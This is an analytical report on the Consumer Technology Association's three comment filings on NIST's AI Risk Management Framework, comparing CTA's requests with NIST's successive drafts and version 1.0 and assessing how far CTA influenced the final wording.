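# The Consumer Technology Association's comments on the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

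## Before September 2021: NIST's assignment and CTA's own AI standards

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) is the main trade association of the US consumer technology industry and owns CES, the annual technology show in Las Vegas. It filed comments with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, in September 2021, April 2022 and September 2022, while NIST was writing its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). The framework is voluntary guidance for organizations that build, deploy or use artificial intelligence. NIST published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023.

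NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, works on measurement science, technical standards and related tools, and does not regulate products. Its guidance is therefore voluntary unless a statute or contract makes it binding. That possibility explains much of the industry's interest. In *Comments on RFI* (2021), the first of the three filings, the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) said the planned framework "may lead to new rules and restrictions" on developing, using and selling AI.

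### The order from Congress

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress ordered NIST to write the framework. The Act is division E of a larger law dated 1 January 2021. Congress gave NIST's director two years from that date to work with public and private organizations on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The framework had to identify and provide standards, guidelines, best practices and procedures for developing such systems. In the same section of the Act, Congress also allowed the director to support the development of voluntary consensus standards, which CTA produces.

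The word "voluntary" was thus in the statute more than eight months before CTA's first filing. NIST could not have written a mandatory framework under this order even if its staff had wanted to, and the fact that version 1.0 is voluntary is no evidence that CTA persuaded anybody. (CTA may have lobbied Congress for the word in 2020. Its comments to NIST cannot settle that.)

NIST began work on the framework on 29 July 2021 with a request for information (RFI), an agency's public call for views before it drafts. The notice, published in the Federal Register (2021), listed eight attributes NIST wanted the framework to have. One was that it be "risk-based, outcome-focused, voluntary, and non-prescriptive", meaning a catalog of outcomes and approaches rather than a single set of requirements for everybody. NIST also wanted plain language, common definitions across all sectors, and a text it could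 update as the technology changed.

In the notice, NIST named the characteristics it already associated with trustworthy AI: accuracy, explainability and interpretability, reliability, privacy, robustness, safety, security, and the mitigation of harmful bias. It also named the principles of transparency, fairness and accountability, so commenters who later raised any of these ideas were not introducing them. NIST intended to draw on existing standards where possible, and one of its twelve topics for comment was which standards, tools and practices already met its criteria. CTA was answering this question, which NIST had put to the public, when it put forward its own standards in September.

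NIST at first gave commenters three weeks. ANSI's *NIST Requests Information to Help Develop an AI Risk Management Framework* (2021) announced an extension from 19 August to 15 September, the day CTA filed its comments. NIST took another sixteen months to finish drafting the framework.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2021 | NIST issues the RFI |
| 15 September 2021 | Extended RFI deadline; CTA's first filing |
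| October 2021 | First workshop |
| December 2021 | Concept paper |
| 17 March 2022 | Initial draft |
| Late March 2022 | Second workshop |
| April 2022 | CTA's second filing |
| 18 August 2022 | Second draft |
| September 2022 | CTA's third filing |
| October 2022 | Third workshop |
| 26 January 2023 | Version 1.0 |

NIST finished the framework a little over three weeks past the two-year mark. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, Tabassi (2023) described it as voluntary, "non-sector specific" and something organizations of all sizes could apply to varying degrees.

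The practical part of the document is the Core, a list of outcomes under four functions. Govern covers an organization's policies, responsibilities and culture. Map covers establishing what a system is for and whom it could affect. Measure covers testing and tracking the risks, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them. One outcome under Govern is that the organization understands, manages and documents its legal obligations around AI. The Core doesn't specify how to achieve these outcomes, so NIST wrote the Playbook, an online companion that suggests actions for each one. Organizations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

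### CTA as lobbyist and standards developer

The Consumer Technology Association traces its roots to the Radio Manufacturers Association of 1924 and says that writing standards has been part of its mission from the start. In June 2019 it had more than 2,200 member companies, 80 percent of them small businesses and startups and others among the world's best-known brands, and it valued the industry at $398 billion. Five years later, Haresign's *Standards Drive Public-Private Partnership Model* gave the membership as more than 1,300 and the industry's value as $505 billion. CTA reinvests the profits from CES in its services to the industry.

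Those services include both policy advocacy and standards. *Shaping the Responsible Future of AI for a Better World*, a 2024 CTA leaflet, calls CTA's position on AI "unique" because the association campaigns for "innovation-friendly rules and guardrails" and also produces consensus standards. CTA writes standards and sells copies to non-members, so it stands to gain when a federal agency points companies towards them. That doesn't make its advice wrong, and other standards developers are in much the same position, but a reader of the filings should keep this interest in mind.

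Dave Wilson, CTA's vice president for technology and standards, signed its 2019 comments to NIST on AI standards. The September 2021 filing on the framework instead carries the names of Douglas Johnson and Michael Petricone, who worked on technology policy and government affairs.

### The comments of June 2019

In 2019 NIST asked how the federal government should take part in developing technical standards for AI. The Consumer Technology Association (2019) replied on 10 June that the United States "should let industry lead the way". It said its members believed that organizations like CTA were already meeting the need for AI standards in good time. CTA argued that the people who work with a technology, including consumers and regulators as well as manufacturers, should decide whether it needs a standard. It also argued that companies must be free to experiment first, because best practices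 have to be learned before they can be standardized.

On the government's role, CTA cited Circular A-119, a policy of the White House Office of Management and Budget. It requires agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of government-unique standards in their purchasing and regulation, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. Agencies must also consult the bodies that write voluntary consensus standards, and take part in the work when this serves the public interest and fits their missions and budgets. In line with this policy, CTA had invited the Food and Drug Administration and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services to join its health-care project.

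In a passage that fits awkwardly with the rest, CTA argued that an agency that already regulates human performance in a field could reasonably take the lead on standards for machines that do the same job. Its examples were airline pilots and autopilots, and broadcast operators and automatic transmitters. Both examples involve binding federal regulation, so CTA evidently accepted limits on industry's lead where a regulator was already active.

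CTA argued most firmly that the need for AI standards is specific to each sector, and that companies would more readily rely on standards written for their own field than on general ones. Congress and NIST instead chose a framework that covers every sector. This conflicts with CTA's position less than it appears to, because a risk management framework is not a technical standard, and CTA was itself drafting a general AI glossary for all of consumer technology. Still, by 2021 CTA was helping to shape a cross-sector document, two years after arguing that cross-sector standards would attract fewer users.

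In August 2019, the federal plan for AI standards called for "deeper, consistent, long-term engagement" by the government, as NIST later told Congress. CTA probably found this acceptable, since it had invited two agencies to take part in its own standards work.

### How a voluntary consensus standard comes about

A voluntary consensus standard is a technical document that interested parties agree on through an open process. Following it is optional unless a law or contract requires it. In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, oversees much of this work. It accredits organizations such as CTA to develop standards and leaves the drafting to them. According to ANSI's *New American National Standard for AI in Health Care* (2020), a document becomes an American National Standard when an accredited developer has sponsored it, the participants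 have reached consensus, the process has met ANSI's "Essential Requirements", and ANSI has approved the result.

Those requirements are procedural. The developer must give notice of the project, let affected parties take part, balance interests so that none dominates, consider objections, hold a vote and hear appeals. ANSI (2023) sums this up as due process, meaning that anyone with a direct and material interest may state a position and the reasons for it, have it considered, and appeal if the outcome harms them. Accreditation therefore gives a buyer some assurance about how people agreed on a standard, but much less about whether the standard is useful.

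According to the Consumer Technology Association's *Standards*, anyone except a member of the press may join a CTA standards committee. CTA members join free of charge, while other companies pay an annual fee based on their revenue.

Voluntary standards sometimes become law through "incorporation by reference," in which an agency cites an industry document in a regulation, giving the cited text legal force within that rule. In March 2023, the Department of Energy incorporated a CTA method for measuring the power consumption of televisions (Federal Register, 2023). None of CTA's AI standards had that status when NIST began its framework.

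### CTA-2089: a glossary

CTA gave its AI work to its R13 committee, which has a working group for health care. The committee's first standard, *Definitions and Characteristics of Artificial Intelligence* (CTA-2089), defines more than 30 terms, including machine learning, model bias, artificial neural network and trustworthiness. The health-care group wrote a companion standard, CTA-2089.1, that defines eleven more. In *CTA Launches First Ever Industry Led Standard*, CTA said the health-care group had 52 organizations and named 48 of them, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, the American Medical Association and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. It did not list the members of the broader committee behind CTA-2089.

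A glossary requires little of developers beyond using words consistently. It helps with terms like "assistive intelligence", which the health-care group defined as software that informs or drives a diagnosis or a patient's treatment while the health care provider makes the final decision. According to the Consumer Technology Association's *About the AI in Health Care Standard* (2020), people often confused this with "autonomous" systems, which act on their own. The distinction matters to a hospital deciding how closely a doctor must watch a product.

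CTA's records give slightly different dates for its AI glossary, CTA-2089. CTA's 2021 filing dates it to 4 March 2020, while the catalogue entry, the Consumer Technology Association's *AI Definitions* (2019), gives December 2019. The edition on the catalogue page is a revision that CTA announced only in September 2023, so the 2019 date probably belongs to the original. CTA's later health-care standard cites the glossary as of February 2020, and JD Supra dates the release of the health-care definitions to 25 February. All of these dates are well before NIST issued its RFI.

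### ANSI/CTA-2090: trustworthiness in health care

The most substantial of the three appeared in February 2021. The Consumer Technology Association's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) is an American National Standard that sets a baseline for calling a health-care AI product trustworthy. It divides trust into human trust (whether people can understand and use the product), technical trust (whether the developer handled the data and training properly) and regulatory trust (whether the product complies with the law). Anandwala (2021), in *CTA Launches New Trustworthiness Standard for AI in Health Care*, reported that the working group had grown to 64 organizations. The announcement names 40 of them, including Philips, Roche, athenahealth and the Joint Commission. Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft were on the earlier list but not this one, though they may be among the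 24 participants it does not name.

Standards developers use "shall" for what a product must do to conform and "should" for what they recommend. Under ANSI/CTA-2090, a developer shall explain any limits of the training data, especially those that might make the model unsuitable for certain groups, regions or periods. This requirement responds to the failure of a speech test for Alzheimer's disease, which a Canadian company had built from recordings of native English speakers. The model mistook other speakers' pauses and pronunciation for signs of illness.

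The product's documentation must also state which functions run automatically and which need a user's approval. The developer must set limits on variation in performance and notify the appropriate stakeholders when the product performs outside them. People must opt in before an organization uses their health data to train a system, at least where the federal health-privacy law does not already cover the data.

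Elsewhere the text is weaker than the word "shall" suggests. Developers shall "make the right decisions on dataset composition", which gives an auditor almost nothing to test. The only data security requirement is to obey the applicable rules, which adds nothing to existing law. The advice on bias is also inconsistent. The text warns that a random split of the data leaves the validation set with the same bias as the training set, then requires random selection as a way to reduce bias. Telling users what the system can and cannot do, perhaps the most basic item, is only a "should" in one list, although a later section requires listing the model's known limitations.

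CTA states at the front of the document that any company, member or not, may sell products that do not conform. According to an annex on the law, explainable algorithms make it easier to assign blame after an injury, which gives developers a reason to avoid being transparent. This point about liability is relevant to voluntary disclosure generally.

### CTA-2096: unfinished in September 2021

*Guidelines for Developing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CTA-2096) comes closest to NIST's subject because it is not limited to health care. It sets out principles for trustworthy AI and a method developers can use to tell stakeholders how a particular application or system follows each one. GlobalSpec's *Guidelines for Developing Trusthworthy Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) lists the standard at 27 pages. The subject falls within R13's remit, but CTA's catalogue entry lists no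 participating organizations.

In September 2021 CTA presented CTA-2096 to NIST among "several recent standards developed by CTA", with a footnote dating it to 20 December 2019. The catalogue entry, the Consumer Technology Association's *Guidelines for Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (2021), gives November 2021. The footnote links to a project page, so December 2019 is most likely when CTA opened the project. That would fit CTA's June 2019 comments, which listed three AI standards under development but not this one. CTA was a little more careful in the text of the filing, where it called CTA-2096 a "project" and reserved "published standard" for ANSI/CTA-2090. Even so, NIST officials would have had to wait until November to consult the published text.

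## September 2021 to August 2022: CTA's first two submissions and NIST's response

### The filing of 15 September 2021

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) sent NIST seven pages of comments addressing six of the twelve topics in the request. It endorsed a voluntary, risk-based and non-prescriptive framework. NIST had proposed the same approach in July, so the additions and changes CTA requested are more informative than its endorsement.

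CTA wanted the framework to distinguish between products by their risk. It argued that medical and diagnostic AI may endanger people, as may industrial systems that work alongside factory staff, while a system that recommends music probably presents very little risk. CTA also wanted NIST to recognize "both perceived and actual risks", but it didn't explain which should count when the two differ. Later in the filing it asked for risks to be "quantifiable, concrete, and evidence-based", which suggests it would favor actual risk.

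CTA urged NIST to consider incorporating or relying on existing work, including CTA's own three standards (one still unpublished) and ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk management then in preparation. It made a similar case for existing laws, citing Europe's data protection regulation and American laws against discrimination in housing, finance and health care. CTA asserted that these laws protect consumers successfully, but offered no evidence. It wanted the framework to include criteria for complying with them and a reminder to anyone drafting new rules that existing laws already set "important ground rules". Compliance criteria suit a risk management document, but the reminder is an argument about regulation, and NIST had said in the July notice that the framework should be "law- and regulation-agnostic" so that organizations could use it under any legal regime.

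CTA's sharpest criticism was that NIST used "risk" and "trust" interchangeably. A company can change one without the other, for example by making a product safer without anyone noticing, or by winning customers' trust through advertising alone. CTA said it could not tell whether the framework was meant to address risk or trust. It also asked whether "risk" included risks to safety, since industries such as health care worry more about those than about business risks.

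CTA also made a more practical suggestion, a taxonomy of failures. It argued that AI projects often go wrong because developers don't know which questions to ask, such as whether they have considered selection bias, that data might "drift" over time, or that users might trust the application too much.

CTA asked NIST to recognize "the benefits of broad data collection", arguing that systems trained on more data, and more varied data, produce more accurate and less biased results. This is often true, as a model learns little about people missing from its training data. But the argument mostly supports collecting representative data, and a company can collect an enormous amount of data that isn't representative. CTA did limit its request to "appropriate" collection. It didn't discuss privacy in this passage, although elsewhere it gave privacy as a reason to limit transparency.

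CTA insisted that the framework "should not form the basis for adopting strict new regulatory obligations", which it said would particularly harm small and medium-sized businesses. Immediately afterwards, it asked NIST to address how policymakers should implement the framework in statute or regulation, and to consider "targeted relief or carve-outs" for smaller entities. Those entities would not need carve-outs from voluntary guidance, so the request makes sense only if CTA thought legislators might turn the framework into obligations anyway and wanted some say over the terms.

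The filing also recommends testing AI with varied groups of people, in different places and languages, as routinely as developers test for bugs. The recommendation is sensible, but whoever drafted it evidently wrote the claim first and meant to find sources later. Footnote 11, which should cite the evidence, instead contains the drafting note "DWT to provide cites for this proposition". NIST had warned that it might publish comments unedited, and the note is still there. CTA did not spell out "DWT", but it probably stands for Davis Wright Tremaine, a US law firm that uses those initials. If so, outside lawyers helped to prepare the filing.

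### The initial draft of March 2022

NIST responded to commenters with a draft *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021) in October and an *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) in December. The concept paper incorporated responses to the July request and discussions at the October workshop. The first full text of the framework, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), is dated 17 March.

In the March text, NIST defined risk as a function of how bad an adverse impact would be and how likely it was, which answered part of CTA's complaint. But NIST also wrote that trustworthiness and risk "are inversely related", linking two ideas CTA had wanted separated. Avanade, a technology consultancy, objected to this sentence in its notes on the draft. It pointed out that an organization can gain trust simply by communicating better, and that riskier systems, such as driverless vehicles, need to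 be more trustworthy. NIST dropped the phrase in August. CTA had not mentioned it in April, so if any single commenter prompted the change, it was more likely Avanade.

NIST gave safety its own heading but did not supply a taxonomy of failures. It classified risks by the qualities a system should have, such as reliability and privacy, and left developers to work out how each might fail. It also kept the framework neutral on law. It acknowledged twice that small firms face different challenges from large ones, but offered them no relief. Under data collection, NIST listed availability, representativeness and suitability as things to consider, but did not mention the benefits of collecting data broadly.

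None of CTA's standards appears in the draft. When NIST asked reviewers whether the text aligned with other work, it named the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and ISO/IEC SC 42, the main international committee on AI standards. CTA had also recommended that committee's ISO/IEC 23894 project, but NIST would almost certainly have known about the committee already.

### Did NIST take up CTA's points?

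In a footnote to its second filing, *Comments on NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) told NIST that "many of CTA's comments on NIST's initial Concept Paper" were now in the framework. It gave three examples: safety as a risk to evaluate, input from diverse stakeholders, and mechanisms for user feedback.

The March draft includes safety, diverse participation and user feedback, but the evidence that they came from CTA is much weaker. Safety was already on NIST's July 2021 list of characteristics. The same notice asked about inclusiveness and the make-up of design teams, so NIST was already considering diverse participation, though CTA went further by recommending that developers involve affected communities. User feedback is the best evidence for CTA's influence. NIST had asked in July about monitoring, evaluation and redress without mentioning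 feedback from users, and CTA then recommended gathering it after a product's launch. By December NIST had included user feedback among the activities of the deployment stage. The timing is consistent with influence, but collecting feedback after a launch is so common that NIST could easily have got the idea from someone else or thought of it independently.

The footnote also cannot be right that comments on the concept paper introduced the three points, because the paper already contained them. It is unclear whether CTA filed such comments at all.

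NIST invited comments on its concept paper by email until 25 January 2022, and other trade groups responded. BSA (2022), which represents software companies, posted its submission on its own website. CTIA, the wireless industry's association, cited its own concept-paper comments when it responded to the March draft. No concept-paper comments from CTA appear to be public. In a letter to two senators, the Consumer Technology Association (2023) described itself as "deeply engaged" in developing the framework and cited only its three known filings in support, although a concept-paper filing would have strengthened the claim.

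CTA most likely mislabeled its September 2021 filing. Each of the footnote's examples matches something in that document: the question about safety, the passages on participation and diverse testing, and the advice on feedback after launch. CTA could still have sent NIST an email that neither side published.

### The filing of 29 April 2022

The second filing is longer and more technical, with comments on each of the four functions in the Core. CTA compared the project favorably with NIST's earlier cybersecurity framework and mostly asked for more detail.

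CTA's most substantial comment concerned companies that buy AI rather than build it. NIST had written that its Govern function applied to them, but CTA found no guidance tailored to their situation. CTA explained that a buyer may know nothing about the data behind a system, and so can't easily judge its accuracy, robustness or bias. The buyer also has to guard against vulnerabilities in someone else's code. Responsibility varies with the product, because customers can't change some systems but adapt others with their own data. CTA wanted NIST to work with industry to determine which obligations belong to developers and which to users.

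CTA argued that fairness depends on circumstances, because there is no universally accepted concept of it and nobody can eliminate bias in every case. It questioned NIST's statement that "sometimes the harm of a system is in its existence", even if the system passes statistical tests of fairness. CTA read this as implying that developers must do more than mitigate harmful bias, without telling them what. It asked NIST to explain the relationship between the two ideas.

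CTA also wanted NIST to acknowledge openly that the goals of trustworthy AI can conflict. It took its examples from NIST's own publication on bias, issued the day before the March draft. A statistically accurate system can still harm a social class, and simpler models, which are easier to explain, can make bias worse because their assumptions fit some groups poorly. CTA concluded that developers need freedom to balance one goal against another. The goals can conflict, as CTA said, but its conclusion needs some care because a developer who is free to trade fairness for accuracy may not be the person who is harmed.

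CTA also objected to the word "accuracy". In machine learning it often means the share of cases a model classifies correctly, which can mislead. If one person in a hundred has a disease, a model that declares everyone healthy is 99 percent accurate but useless. CTA proposed "correctness or usefulness" in one place and "metric approved for algorithmic use" in another. The second is a strange choice for an association wary of prescription, because it raises the question of who would approve the metric. NIST had also used "accuracy" more broadly than the narrow meaning, listing false positive and false negative rates, precision and recall among the ways to examine it. The model in the disease example would have zero recall.

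CTA recommended impact assessments both during development and at deployment. These are structured reviews of what a system might do and to whom. CTA also suggested that sellers of AI state clearly what their systems can and cannot do, an element it took from its own CTA-2096. Its smaller requests included guidance on decommissioning systems and on risks that nobody can measure.

### Flexibility and fixed categories

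CTA praised NIST for letting organizations define their own risk thresholds, but later complained that the draft "leaves it to organizations to assess risk". It asked NIST to work with industry on categories such as low, medium and high, each with a corresponding level of mitigation. CTA again used music recommendation as its low-risk example. It said systems that affect housing, health care, employment or credit might be higher risk, and law enforcement uses would be high risk.

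These positions are partly compatible. NIST could have suggested categories and left companies free to depart from them, and CTA did call for "nimble" categories. CTA had also argued in September that engineers can do more with concrete risks than with abstract principles, and a category with matching measures is more concrete than an instruction to consider the context.

A published list of high-risk uses is easy to copy into a statute. Once a federal agency has identified employment and credit as high risk, a legislator who wants to regulate them has much less work to do, and CTA had opposed using the framework in this way. The benefits would also be uneven. A company selling a music service could show customers and regulators a federal "low risk" label, while a company selling hiring software would be more likely to attract scrutiny. I would read the proposal differently if CTA had offered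 only a method for sorting systems, but it also offered examples.

CTA's request for immunity is harder to reconcile with its preference for a light touch from government. CTA noted that others had suggested regulatory safe harbors, which protect an organization from some liability if it follows stated practices. It went further, writing that methods for removing bias "should be within a broad immunity" so that developers and users have an incentive to use them. In a footnote, it quoted a comparison with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which removed websites' liability for the actions of their users.

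There is a reasonable argument for immunity, though CTA barely made it. Fear of liability can discourage a company from testing its product for bias, because testing creates a record that a plaintiff may later use. But "broad" immunity could also protect a company whose mitigation was careless or mostly for show, and leave a person wrongly refused a loan without a remedy. Only legislators, not NIST, could grant such immunity. CTA raised safe harbors again after NIST published the final framework.

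### The second draft of August 2022

NIST received comments on the March draft from about 90 organizations and individuals. Those listed in NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) include Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, the IEEE, CTA and several other trade associations. With so many commenters, a match between one filing and the next draft is weak evidence that the filing caused the change.

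The second draft, also titled *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), is dated 18 August.

| Subject | Initial draft, March 2022 | Second draft, August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Algorithmic processes that learn from data | Engineered or machine-based systems that generate outputs for human-defined objectives |
| Accuracy | A separate characteristic, concerned with relationships in the training data | Part of "valid and reliable", defined as closeness to true values |
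| Third-party systems | One category, under Govern | Categories under Govern, Map and Manage |
| Training | "Awareness education and training" in AI risk management for staff and partners | "Training" in AI risk management for the same people |
| Tradeoffs | Needed to combine low risk with good performance | "Always involved" |

The new definition of AI partly met CTA's requests. CTA had asked NIST to compare its key definitions with those in other frameworks, and NIST adapted the new one from the OECD and an ISO/IEC standard. But CTA had also wanted definitions that would "narrow and focus" the scope of the Map function, and the new definition is broader than the previous one. A system no longer has to learn from data to qualify, so software that produces recommendations from hand-written rules could now count as AI.

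NIST kept the word "accuracy" but partly addressed the concern behind CTA's objection by adding that developers should always pair accuracy measurements with clearly defined test sets and details of the test method. With those details, a reader can see, for example, that a score of 99 percent means little if 99 percent of the test cases were healthy people, because a system could get that score by labeling everyone healthy.

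The second draft came closest to CTA's reasoning on third-party systems. NIST now explained that a developer's methods for measuring risk may not match the deployer's, or may not be visible to the deployer, much the same difficulty CTA had described for buyers. It also added outcomes for mapping and monitoring third-party risks, and an appendix describing the roles of procurers and outside vendors. NIST still did not divide the obligations between developer and deployer, and it called the decision whether and how to use AI "the joint responsibility of all AI actors".

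The March draft already included an outcome on educating and training staff, so CTA's request that NIST acknowledge "training, awareness, and education" suggests that CTA's drafters had overlooked it. In August, NIST shortened the wording by dropping "awareness" and "education", which left CTA with slightly less than the March draft had offered.

The March draft had also mentioned tradeoffs, but NIST addressed them more directly in August. It wrote that the importance of each characteristic varies with the situation, and that measurement should give managers a traceable basis for decisions when characteristics conflict. This partly provides the flexibility CTA wanted, on the condition that organizations have evidence for how they balance the characteristics.

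NIST's changes on impact assessments match CTA's comments more closely. NIST had not used the term in March, but in August it recommended impact assessments as a way to understand harms in context, made them an input to the Manage function, and described the work of AI impact assessors in the appendix. CTA's suggestion was the same in substance, though it had placed the assessments under Measure. NIST also added outcomes on documenting the limits of a system's knowledge and of the conditions in which it works. These resemble CTA's suggestion about stating limitations, but they require an organization to write the limits down, whereas CTA had wanted sellers to communicate them to buyers.

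NIST moved away from CTA on fairness and risk categories. CTA had asked what fairness required beyond mitigating bias. NIST removed the sentence about harm lying in a system's existence, but replaced it with a statement that "systems in which biases are mitigated are not necessarily fair", because they may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities, for example. On risk categories, the March draft had at least given "low, medium, or high" as an example of risk levels. In August, NIST deleted those words and told organizations to prioritize the risks they judged highest.

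Some of CTA's requests from September 2021 fared better in NIST's second draft. NIST added a Govern outcome on legal obligations, which is close to CTA's proposal on compliance with existing law. A new appendix on how AI differs from ordinary software covers all three of CTA's questions about failure: data that misrepresents the setting in which people will use a system, data that becomes outdated, and the false belief that AI works well everywhere. The appendix is a list of risks rather than the checklist for developers that CTA had in mind, but it is the closest either draft comes to a taxonomy of failures. It also lists AI's reliance on large volumes of data as a risk, although CTA had asked NIST to recognize the benefits of broad data collection.

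NIST still had not included CTA's standards. It took its definitions from the OECD, ISO and a White House circular, but it invited organizations to propose material for an online resource center that would accompany the framework. Non-profit bodies could propose resources they charge for, so CTA could have submitted standards that it sells.

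## September 2022 to January 2023: CTA's last submission and the final framework

### The filing of 29 September 2022

The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) filed its third set of comments on 29 September 2022, NIST's deadline for responses to the second draft. The five-page filing is the shortest and most positive of the three. CTA saw "measurable improvements" in the draft and agreed with NIST that trying to eliminate all risk can be counterproductive. Many of its requests repeated points from April, some in wording distinctive enough that readers can check whether it appears in the final framework.

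CTA's main concerns again included companies that buy AI from others. It wanted NIST to assign specific responsibilities to developers and to acquirers, and thought this might matter most for general-purpose systems that other companies build into larger products. It also proposed that all parties ensure that the systems they develop and deploy "as standalone or integrated components" are trustworthy, and that suppliers of data sets take whatever measures they can against bias.

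CTA asked that developers design their systems so that buyers can fine-tune them, or train them further on their own data. It also asked that developers document a system's limitations and how a buyer can reduce them. The design recommendation is rather specific for an association that wanted a non-prescriptive framework. Fine-tuning can make a model fit a buyer's customers better, but in the second draft NIST had mentioned it only as a source of risk, in cases where a company trains a system in one field and fine-tunes it for another.

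CTA pointed out that models differ in their construction and data, and that sometimes nobody can measure the risk. It asked NIST to explain what to do in those cases, and to state that a missing measurement does not imply "high or infinite risk". Otherwise, CTA feared, companies might halt a project or add pointless safeguards just because they couldn't measure the risk. That worry is fair, but a missing measurement isn't evidence of safety either, and CTA didn't ask NIST to say so.

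CTA also complained that NIST had ignored its April request about decommissioning. This was not quite right, because the second draft listed decommissioning among the things that plans for monitoring a deployed system should cover. Similarly, CTA asked NIST to move the weighing of benefits against risks from the Playbook into the framework, although NIST had already written there that decisions to deploy AI should take account of "relative risks, impacts, costs, and benefits".

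In the Playbook, NIST had suggested that organizations check whether their policies incorporate the characteristics of trustworthy AI. One of CTA's objections was that some of the resulting information could reach "nefarious actors", who might skew outside feedback to change a system in their favor. That danger seems remote, since an organization can keep a record without publishing it.

### What changed in version 1.0

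The table compares the main requests in this filing with the second draft and with the framework that NIST published four months later.

| CTA's request, September 2022 | Second draft, August 2022 | Version 1.0, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Address decommissioning | One item in a list under Manage | A separate outcome, GOVERN 1.7, as well as the item under Manage |
| State that unmeasurable risk is not necessarily high | Only a warning that poorly understood risks are hard to measure | Unmeasurable risk implies neither high nor low risk |
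| Make all parties answerable for standalone systems and components | "Shared responsibility of all AI actors" | All parties should manage risk in standalone systems and components |
| Encourage developers to try different transparency tools | Nothing | Encouragement to test them together with deployers |
| Divide duties between developers and acquirers | No division | No division |
| Design systems for fine-tuning, and tell buyers about limitations | Documentation of limits, but nothing on design for fine-tuning | Also documentation of remaining risks to buyers and users; still nothing on design for fine-tuning |
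| Add four steps on data risk to Map | Availability, representativeness and suitability of data | The same three considerations |
| Add explicit cybersecurity guidance | A short section on security and resilience | A longer section, with references to NIST's existing security frameworks |
| Anticipate unintended consequences | Feedback on unanticipated negative impacts | Also anticipation of risks from uses beyond the intended ones |

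Four of these rows contain wording in version 1.0 that closely follows CTA's.

The most striking example is decommissioning. GOVERN 1.7, one of the numbered outcomes in the framework's Core, was new in January. In it, NIST expects organizations to have procedures for "decommissioning and phasing out" AI systems without adding to risk or harming "the organization's trustworthiness". CTA's request contains both phrases. NIST is unlikely to have arrived at the second independently, because almost everywhere else the framework treats trustworthiness as a property of AI systems, not of the companies that own them. NIST also corrected CTA's wording by changing "and" to "or". CTA had asked that decommissioning not "increase risks and decrease trustworthiness", which, read literally, permits either one alone.

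NIST wrote in version 1.0 that all parties should manage risk in the systems they "develop, deploy, or use as standalone or integrated components". The phrase "standalone or integrated components" is CTA's. NIST replaced CTA's duty to ensure that systems are trustworthy with a duty to manage their risks, which a company can carry out. It also added the word "use", so the sentence covers a business that runs a purchased system without changing it.

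NIST changed the substance of the sentence about unmeasurable risk. Version 1.0 states that being unable to measure risks appropriately does not imply that a system "necessarily poses either a high or low risk". This gave CTA the protection it wanted against an assumption of high risk, but also ruled out an assumption of low risk, so a company can't cite a lack of measurements as a reason to proceed. NIST also amended an outcome under Measure to call for documenting risks that an organization "cannot" measure as well as those it chooses not to.

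NIST also kept its advice to stop dangerous projects. In the second draft, it had written that development and deployment should cease safely in some cases of the highest risk, such as when severe harm is already occurring. For version 1.0, it replaced "highest risk" with "unacceptable negative risk levels". CTA had not asked NIST to delete this advice, but it clarifies the passage on missing data. Read together, they mean that imminent or actual serious harm is a reason to halt a project, but missing data alone is not.

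The fourth passage concerns transparency tools such as model cards and system cards, which describe what an AI model or system is for and how it performs. CTA wrote that nobody had established which method was best, so NIST should encourage developers to try several and to "follow industry standards at the time a model is in use". NIST encouraged developers to try different tools but left out industry standards. It added that developers should test the tools in cooperation with deployers, so that people use the systems as intended.

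### Other commenters with the same requests

Comments from the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association for information and communications technology companies, considerably weaken the case for crediting CTA with these passages. ITI also wrote that an inability to measure risk does not imply "high or infinite risk", and it said in the same words as CTA that developers "should be encouraged to test out different types of transparency tools". Both associations queried the same two parts of the Playbook and warned of "nefarious actors". Both also wanted NIST's profiles, which apply the framework to a particular use, to cover entities that "build and deploy their own models".

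That is too much overlap for coincidence. One association probably borrowed from the other, or both worked from a shared text, perhaps supplied by a company that belonged to both. Neither filing mentions borrowing or a shared text, or indicates who wrote the sentences first.

NIST's statement on unmeasurable risk is closer in wording to ITI's than to CTA's. CTA wrote of "the absence of an ability" to measure risk, whereas ITI and NIST both wrote "inability". ITI also referred to risks that "cannot be appropriately measured", and NIST used "appropriately" too. The two groups' requests on transparency tools are so similar that it's impossible to tell from NIST's text which one its staff used, if they used only one. CTA's additional point about industry standards might have settled the matter, but NIST omitted it.

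ITI had also raised the end of a system's life before CTA did. In its comments on the concept paper and both drafts, it asked for a "retirement phase" because shutting down a system creates its own risks, such as failing to delete data as the law requires. ITI preferred the word "retirement", explaining that an international standard treats decommissioning as only one way to retire a system. NIST used CTA's vocabulary, so CTA most likely supplied the words of GOVERN 1.7, though ITI may well have helped put the subject on NIST's agenda.

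The phrase "standalone or integrated components" does not appear in ITI's filing or in the edits proposed by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. Its absence there is good but not conclusive evidence of CTA's influence. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists about 75 commenters, including Google, Intel, Microsoft, BSA and the US Chamber of Commerce, and any of them could have used the same phrase. NIST also held its third workshop in October, after CTA had filed.

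### How NIST used comments

NIST took some of its wording from the comments it received. UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) suggested that organizations' risk management efforts "will be enhanced by identifying and tracking emergent risks", and NIST adopted the sentence. The response also proposed adding "abuse/misuse" to a passage on hostile uses of a model, and NIST added both words. It had also urged NIST to keep the advice on halting development. If NIST needed persuading on that point, the UC Berkeley researchers are more likely than any industry group to have persuaded it.

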